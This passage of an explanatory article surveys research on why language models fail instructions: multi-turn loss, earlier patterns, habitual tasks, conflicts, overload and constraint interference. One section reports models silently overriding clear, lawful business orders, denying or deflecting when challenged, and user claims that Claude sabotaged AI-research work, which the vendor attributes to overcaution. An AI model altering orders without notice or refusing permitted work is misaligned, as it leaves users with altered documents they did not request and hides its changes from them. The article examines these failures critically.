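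To draw the chart, the model has to make assumptions, and it might choose a single chart covering all three years on file. When the manager asks for two charts, the model splits the figures into regional and monthly totals. These share no column, so the link the manager requests in the third message fails. After the fourth message, the model may cut the timeline to twelve months but leave the regional totals covering all three years.

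Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Their evidence is indirect because they compared replies by length and, unlike Dutta and colleagues, did not count the assumptions. Among runs of the same model on the same instruction, those with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, while those with the longest scored 35.6. Shorter replies did better in five of the six tasks.

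Later answers also seem to build on earlier ones. Across four tasks, the final answers in split conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer, at 850 characters instead of 668. The sales code might still contain parts of the abandoned single chart.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier answers influence its final one. In finished conversations, they replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would probably have happened in a plain rerun, since the models' output varied somewhat even at a temperature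 of zero.

Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average across all six tasks, about a seventh of the loss from splitting the instruction. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points for commands to other software but lowered them by 13.3 for Python, where those replies presumably contained useful work. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length had nearly the same effect as replacing them with the single word, so the benefit doesn't come only from shortening the conversation.

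The model's first attempt doesn't always cause the failure. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and in 100 of those, more than one did. Replacing an early reply helped only slightly more than replacing a late one.

A model may also neglect details from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. In the manager's case, the model would be most likely to neglect the requests for two charts and for a link.

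### What restores the lost performance

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the details. In one, each message restated all the earlier pieces along with the new one. In the other, the conversation ran as usual and a final message restated everything. These are average scores over the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
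| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A final message restates everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces at once, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

When a final message restates the details, GPT-4o has the same list as in a new conversation, yet it scores 14 points lower. Only the earlier turns can explain the gap, so this is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that they do harm. A final restatement is also hard to use in practice, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

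Lowering the temperature helped much less when instructions were split across turns than when they came in a single message. With complete instructions, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In split conversations, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

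Reasoning before answering did not help either. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their performance, close to the average for all fifteen models. Their replies were about a third longer, which may have introduced more assumptions. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Laban and colleagues also told GPT-4o that details might be missing and that it could ask for them. Its average score rose by one point.

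"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" advises users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. They can ask the model to list everything they have requested so far, check the list and paste it into a new chat.

Software can do something similar automatically. *ERGO* (2025) resets the conversation when a measure of the model's uncertainty indicates a problem. Compared with ordinary split conversations, this raised aptitude by 24.7% and cut unreliability by 35.3%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite unclear messages as explicit instructions. It attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users express and what models understand, not to a lack of capability. The control with all the pieces in one message partly supports this explanation. It shows that models can do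 the tasks, but also that they understand the wording of the pieces well enough.

Training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait for the details and then answer as they would have answered the complete instruction, and reports that this can largely close the gap. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep a short running record of the conversation instead of relying on the full history. The training used only maths problems split across turns, but the benefit carried over to harder maths and to questions about long documents.

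### Has the loss shrunk?

Microsoft's public code repository, *Lost in Conversation*, lets other researchers repeat the test. Laban's team has rerun it on models from GPT-5 onward. The average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

The real improvement may be smaller because the two results seem to use different baselines. The original 39% loss is relative to the unsplit instruction, but The Decoder says the new comparison is between split instructions and all the pieces in a single prompt. Measured against all the pieces at once, the original loss was about 36%.

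Li and colleagues' repetition, from September 2026, includes an older model for comparison. They measured the loss in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the six tasks:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 29% fewer points than GPT-4o, so OpenAI has made some progress. But GPT-4o itself lost more in Laban and colleagues' original tests, at 28.4 points. The change in set-up therefore made a bigger difference than the change of model, and comparing a new model's loss with the original figures would greatly overstate the improvement. Among other differences, Li and colleagues used a temperature of zero and scored only the final answer.

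The loss also occurs when a model can look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require several facts into pieces and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven document-retrieval systems. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. These losses are smaller than 39%, but that isn't evidence that models have improved, because short factual answers leave less to revise than a program does. Some of the loss came from the search, because the reworded pieces retrieved worse documents.

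### Do real users talk like this?

Few people reveal their requirements one at a time without ever commenting on the answers. A manager who wanted two charts and got one will say so, as Dutta and colleagues' simulated user would, but Laban and colleagues' simulated user moves on to its next detail. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation.

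"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tests whether the number of pieces matters by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Splitting them in two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. The paper concludes that adding more pieces makes little difference, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces. All 31 instructions were unusually complex, so the loss should be smaller when a user adds one detail to a simple request.

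In other ways, the simulated user is easier to deal with than a real one, because it never changes its mind and always supplies every detail eventually. Laban and colleagues argue that this probably makes their results underestimate the problem.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this with a more realistic simulated user, UserLM-8b, which they trained on the users' side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. On 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. However, UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own. Some of the lower score must therefore come from details the assistant never received.

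Data from real people show a similar decline but don't establish its cause. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 two turns later. But a follow-up is a new question and may be harder than the first. To measure the loss for real users, researchers would need to collect conversations in which people added details over several turns, combine each person's details into one message, and give that message to the same model in a new chat.

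## How these failures differ from other instruction-following errors

When a manager wants two linked charts and receives one, the output alone doesn't show what went wrong. The prompt may have left the layout open, or the model may have failed to follow a clearly stated requirement. A restatement test helps to separate these cases. The manager states the missing requirement plainly and runs the prompt again. If the failure disappears, the original prompt was underspecified. If it remains, the cause is something else, and adding more detail probably won't help.

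The test makes the same comparison as an omission test, but it starts from an observed failure rather than a list of requirements.

### The restatement test on the sales request

Suppose a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time" and gets a single line chart. The manager then opens a new conversation and types "Show me sales by region and over time, in two charts. Clicking a region in one should change the other."

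| New output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Two linked charts | The model could do this all along and lacked the instruction |
| Two charts, but clicking does nothing | The first prompt was underspecified, and the model also has trouble building links |
| One chart again | The model is not acting on a clear instruction |
| Two linked charts with wrong totals | The added requirement has disturbed the rest of the work |

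The manager should run each prompt several times. In the invented results for the omission test, the model linked the charts in 1 of 50 runs without the instruction and in 38 of 50 with it. Stating the requirement prevented 37 of 49 failures, and the other 12 need another explanation. Someone who ran the new prompt only once would have a 24% chance of seeing a failure and wrongly concluding that the missing instruction had not caused the original one.

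*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control devices, is close to a published version of this test. It gives nine models the same tasks in eight styles of instruction, one of which leaves out details. OpenAI's Astra completed 36.3 percentage points fewer tasks in that style than with a standard template, a relative fall of 44.7%. Those figures imply that its completion rate fell from about 81% to 45%. Of the roughly 55 failures per 100 tasks when details were missing, stating the details would fix about 36, and the other 19 or so must have another cause.

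Astra still got much of each task right when details were missing. The share of device settings it got right fell by 22.8 points, a smaller drop than in the share of tasks it completed. Colloquial instructions that kept every requirement hurt performance less than leaving details out did. This is good evidence that missing information matters more than informal phrasing, although some of the vague tasks may have been impossible to complete as intended because nothing in them identified the original target.

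### Where the test can mislead

A model can still fail after an instruction is restated because the restatement is badly worded. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different ways of writing the standing instructions that coding agents read before working on a project. Claude Opus 5 complied 78.0% of the time with direct instructions and 64.2% with conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time in every style, so its failures had little to do with wording. A tester should therefore try at least two plain wordings before ruling out the prompt as the cause.

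The test also can't distinguish an omitted requirement from a loosely phrased one, because stating the requirement plainly fixes the failure in both cases. The tester has to reread the first prompt to see whether it already contained the requirement in other words.

Nor can anyone restate a requirement whose absence they haven't noticed.

### When earlier answers set a pattern

The manager needs to run the test in a new conversation because earlier answers can outweigh a clear instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how strongly a model's pretrained tendency to continue a pattern competes with instruction following.

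In their experiment, the user's first message tells the model to do something in every answer, such as reply "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant appears to have done something else, such as reply "EU". They then ask a new question and record whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern. They tested 13 models at twelve conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length.

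Some instructions required a fixed phrase. Others required a full answer, such as a translation into French, code in JavaScript or a reply in a casual style. The table shows how often models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. GPT-5.2 and Hermes had reasoning turned off.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
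| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed phrases, nine of the thirteen models had fallen to 50% or less by the third contrary answer. The instruction also gets further from the final question as the conversation grows, which may explain some of the decline in long conversations but can't explain much of a failure after one to three short turns.

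Repeating identical text seems to matter most. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller had the assistant label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers. The models did about as badly as with fixed phrases. They did at least as well as on the full-answer tasks when asked to write a few factual sentences on an unrelated topic. Charts and reports vary more than one-word replies, so they should be less vulnerable.

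The content of the instruction also mattered, far more for some models than others. With fixed phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training, such as to say that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful, but only 6% of instructions to say the opposite.

In a separate comparison, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full answers. Hermes's scores rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%, respectively. In some runs, however, Hermes reasoned correctly about the conflict but still gave the answer that matched the pattern.

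The simulated user never objects to contrary answers, but this is a weak defence of the models after only one such answer, especially since the instruction explicitly applied to every question in the conversation. After fifty contrary answers without a complaint, a person might reasonably assume that the user had dropped the rule.

The set-up is artificial because the researchers wrote the contrary answers themselves, but similar failures occur in ordinary chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen3 explained nested Python functions in a long tutorial. The user then typed "Reflect on your response", and the model wrote another tutorial on the same subject. This case is less clear-cut because "reflect" could mean several things, though none of them involves writing a second tutorial.

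Losses in instruction-following over several turns can look much the same whether the model starts with only some of the details, as in Laban and colleagues' study, or with the complete instruction, as in Camassa and Shiller's. In either case, a good first remedy is to start a new conversation with everything in one message.

### When the request departs from the usual task

A model may also do the task it usually does with a certain kind of material instead of following a clear instruction, even in a new conversation. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* by asking models for unusual answers: an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum.

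To exclude questions that a model simply can't answer, they first recorded its answer ŷˢ under the ordinary instruction. They then recorded its answer ŷⁿˢ under the unusual one. With y as the correct answer to the ordinary task, the instruction-following failure rate is

IFFR = P(ŷⁿˢ = y | ŷˢ = y).

If a model gets 80 of 100 ordinary questions right, and still gives the ordinary answer to 60 of those 80 when told not to, its IFFR is 75%.

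They tested five sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, with three wordings of each instruction. These are average failure rates on one dataset of each kind:

| Parameters | Questions on a passage | Film reviews | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

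The smallest model correctly identified the sentiment of film reviews 82.5% of the time, so it could do the task. But it almost never reversed its answer when asked to, while the largest model usually did.

The figures for sums are less informative for the smallest models. The smallest model solved only 8.7% of the 180 ordinary sums, so its failure rate is based on only about 16 questions. It gave the ordinary answer more often (14.8%) when told to double it, perhaps because those instructions told it to solve the problem first.

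Comparing the three wordings shows which failures come from habit. On passage questions, the smallest model's failure rate barely changed with the wording. But on sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed an average of 57.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the wordings. It must have followed at least one wording far more often than another, so restating the instruction plainly could have fixed many of those failures.

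Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning, and for two of the three tasks they used only the scores for the first token of the answer. The models therefore could not write down the correct option before choosing a different one. Reasoning might well reduce these errors, as it did when Camassa and Shiller tested patterns.

Large models have similar trouble when familiar rules change. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, in which a capture also destroys nearby pieces. In each of the 200 positions, the best move in ordinary chess is a serious blunder in atomic chess. As with Hermes, the agents sometimes identified a move as bad and then played it.

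Habit doesn't explain every failure on a simple instruction, though. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned models exam questions and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. Average accuracy was 63.1% when the labels were numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. If habit were the cause, accuracy should have been highest with letters, which exam questions normally use. The scoring accepted only the bare label, so the errors include both wrong answers and correct answers in the wrong format. Giving the models three worked examples did not significantly improve accuracy. The models are old, and compressing them to fit on one graphics card may have made them less reliable.

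### Clear orders changed without notice

A model can understand an instruction and still write something else. If it explains the change, the user can accept or reject it. A silent override, in which the model changes the instruction without mentioning it, is much harder to deal with. For example, if a manager asks for a contract that charges no interest on late payments and the model silently includes an interest clause, the clause may go out to a customer unless the manager rereads the whole contract.

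*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) reports how often this happens. AlShikh sent 145 lawful, clearly worded business requests to each of 15 models, for 2,175 evaluations. The requests covered 12 business areas and included drafting payment terms, writing a staff policy and updating a company's internal software interface. A model passed if it wrote what the request specified or kept its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft.

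| Model | Orders silently overridden |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The difference between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be chance. The two Claude percentages may slightly understate it because they count missing results as compliance. Excluding missing results, the rates are 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2, which implies 11 missing results for Opus and 25 for Fable.

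The rates for particular areas are less certain. The two Claude models overrode 70.8% of legal requests, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and 66.7% of requests in one area of human resources, compared with 5.1% for the others. Each area had only about a dozen requests, so each Claude figure comes from about 24 responses.

All these rates also depend on what counts as an alteration. A lawyer might regard "to the extent the law permits" as standard drafting, while the person who ordered the clause might say it weakens the terms. This could partly explain why the other models also had a fairly high rate on legal work. To check this, lawyers and managers could judge the same drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

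AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in how competing models perform. This makes replication by someone without such an interest more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

The study also challenged the Claude models, over four turns, on 65 of the overrides. In 75.4% of cases, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. An admission under pressure is weak evidence of why the change happened, since models tend to agree with users who accuse them of something. Models can also be poor judges of their own behaviour. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow Camassa and Shiller's instructions 13.8% of the time, but did so 93.1% of the time.

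Anthropic had responded to a related complaint a few days before the study appeared. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to excessive caution. A spokesperson said that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is running, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. This response doesn't address contracts or staff policies, but it shows why overrides are hard to diagnose. A user sees only weaker work, whether the model changed the instruction or lacked the skill to carry it out.

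It can be reasonable for a model to object to an order. A clause may expose the company to a risk that the manager hasn't considered, and a good lawyer would point this out in a note beside the draft rather than quietly rewrite the clause. The note gives the same protection as a rewrite and leaves the decision with the manager.

Models also often fail to mention problems when instructions contradict each other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas with equal authority. When asked directly whether both could be satisfied, models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. When doing the task without being asked, they stated the conflict in 22%, mentioned some tension in 36% and didn't mention it in 42%. The 72% may overstate how often they notice the conflict unprompted, since a direct question can prompt the answer. Su and Cardie's models likewise called many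 clear questions ambiguous when asked.

Declaring which instruction takes priority may not resolve a conflict between instructions, so it is safer to remove the conflict from the prompt. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models favour certain types of constraint whatever their stated priority. Appeals to authority or expertise influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the developer or the user.

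### Too many constraints at once

A prompt with no conflicts can still contain more requirements than a model reliably follows. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which compliance fell as contexts became longer and instructions more complex.

A longer list of requirements will produce more failures even if the model meets each one as reliably as before. Suppose it meets each requirement 98.7% of the time, as Yang and colleagues' models did when a requirement stood alone. If errors are independent, it will meet all 19 requirements in 0.987¹⁹ = 78% of outputs. Those failures are just small errors accumulating, whereas in overload the rate for each requirement also falls. At 85.0%, GPT-4o's average with 19 requirements, the same calculation gives about 5%.

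A tester can check for overload by removing half of the other requirements and seeing whether the model now meets the one it missed. If it does, the missed requirement may instead have conflicted with one of those removed, so the tester should then put them back one at a time. A gradual decline in how often the model meets the requirement suggests overload, and a sudden failure suggests a conflict.

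### Constraints that harm the task itself

In the cases above, the model misses a requirement, but a model can also meet the requirements and get the underlying task wrong. For example, a manager who asks for sales figures and adds rules about length, tone and headings might receive a summary that follows those rules but gives an incorrect total.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with constraints that the model had already met without being told. They gave each model math problems, coding tasks and questions that require several facts, and kept the tasks it solved. From each successful answer they derived five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same task with these constraints added. For example, if the answer had used two linear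 equations, the new prompt could require the model to use them.

Their score is the share of previously solved tasks that the model still solves:

SustainScore = P(correct with constraints | correct without constraints).

A score of 100% means that the constraints did no harm. These are the results for five of the 21 models, along with their accuracy on IFEval by instruction:

| Model | IFEval | Maths | Several facts | Code | Average |
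|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 90.9% | 80.1% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-Z1-32B both scored about 90% on IFEval. But when constraints were added to programming tasks they had already solved, GPT-4.1 mini failed nearly half of them and GLM-Z1-32B failed at least half. A high score for following constraints evidently doesn't mean that a model can follow them while also solving the task.

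Constraints don't account for the whole loss, however. Because Qi and colleagues kept only tasks that a model had already solved, some would probably fail on any second attempt with a changed prompt. In their control, six models redid the maths tasks with a longer paraphrase and no constraints, and lost 5.4% of their successes on average, compared with 10.6% with constraints. About half of the loss in maths therefore seems to come from simply changing the prompt.

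The losses on code are much larger, so the same explanation probably doesn't account for most of them. But five of the 21 models have exactly the same accuracy on unconstrained code, 77.1%, which would be a strange coincidence. The code results need checking before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Qi and colleagues found two main kinds of failure. In one, the constraints led the model away from a correct line of reasoning. In the other, the model found the right solution but left something out or returned it in an unusable form. The model also gave more attention to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones. The constraints may therefore have distracted it, though a hard task could cause both the extra attention and the failure.

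Performance dropped most with the first few constraints, then levelled off. Removing one rule from a list of five may therefore improve performance only slightly. This is another reason to leave out requirements that the model meets by default.

### Finding the cause

If the model still fails after the instruction is restated plainly, removing parts of the context can narrow down the cause. The tester can start a new conversation, then remove the other requirements, then ask for the failed requirement alone. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, be falling back on a familiar task or be overriding the instruction. A single output can show more than one of these errors. The remedies below for silent overrides and interference are reasonable, but they still need testing.

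| Error | What the prompt contains | What the output shows | Test that identifies it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Nothing about the requirement | The model's default | State the requirement and run the prompt again | State it, or have the model ask |
| Ambiguous wording | Words with two or more readings | One reading, carried out properly | Reword the prompt so that one reading remains | Specify the reading, or have the model cover both |
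| Loose phrasing | The requirement in unexpected words | A simpler task, or a skill that doesn't load | Substitute the usual term | Use that term, or improve the skill's description |
| Lack of ability | A clear requirement | An attempt that doesn't work, such as a dead link | Ask for that requirement alone | A better model, or software that checks the result |
| Earlier pattern | A clear instruction, then contrary answers | The same form as the earlier answers | Repeat the instruction in a new conversation | A new conversation, or more reasoning |
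| Familiar task | A clear but unusual instruction | A good answer to the usual task | Compare it with the answer to the usual request | A larger model, or wording that rules out the usual task |
| Conflicting instructions | Requirements that no output can meet together | One requirement met, often with no mention of the other | Remove one and run the prompt again | Resolve the conflict before prompting |
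| Silent override | A clear, lawful order | A weaker or altered version, with no notice | Compare the draft with the order point by point | Ask for objections in a separate list |
| Overload | Many compatible requirements | Most requirements met and a few missed | Remove half of the others | State only what the model would otherwise miss |
| Interference | A task the model can do, plus constraints | An error in the task itself | Remove the constraints | Do the task first and format the result afterwards |
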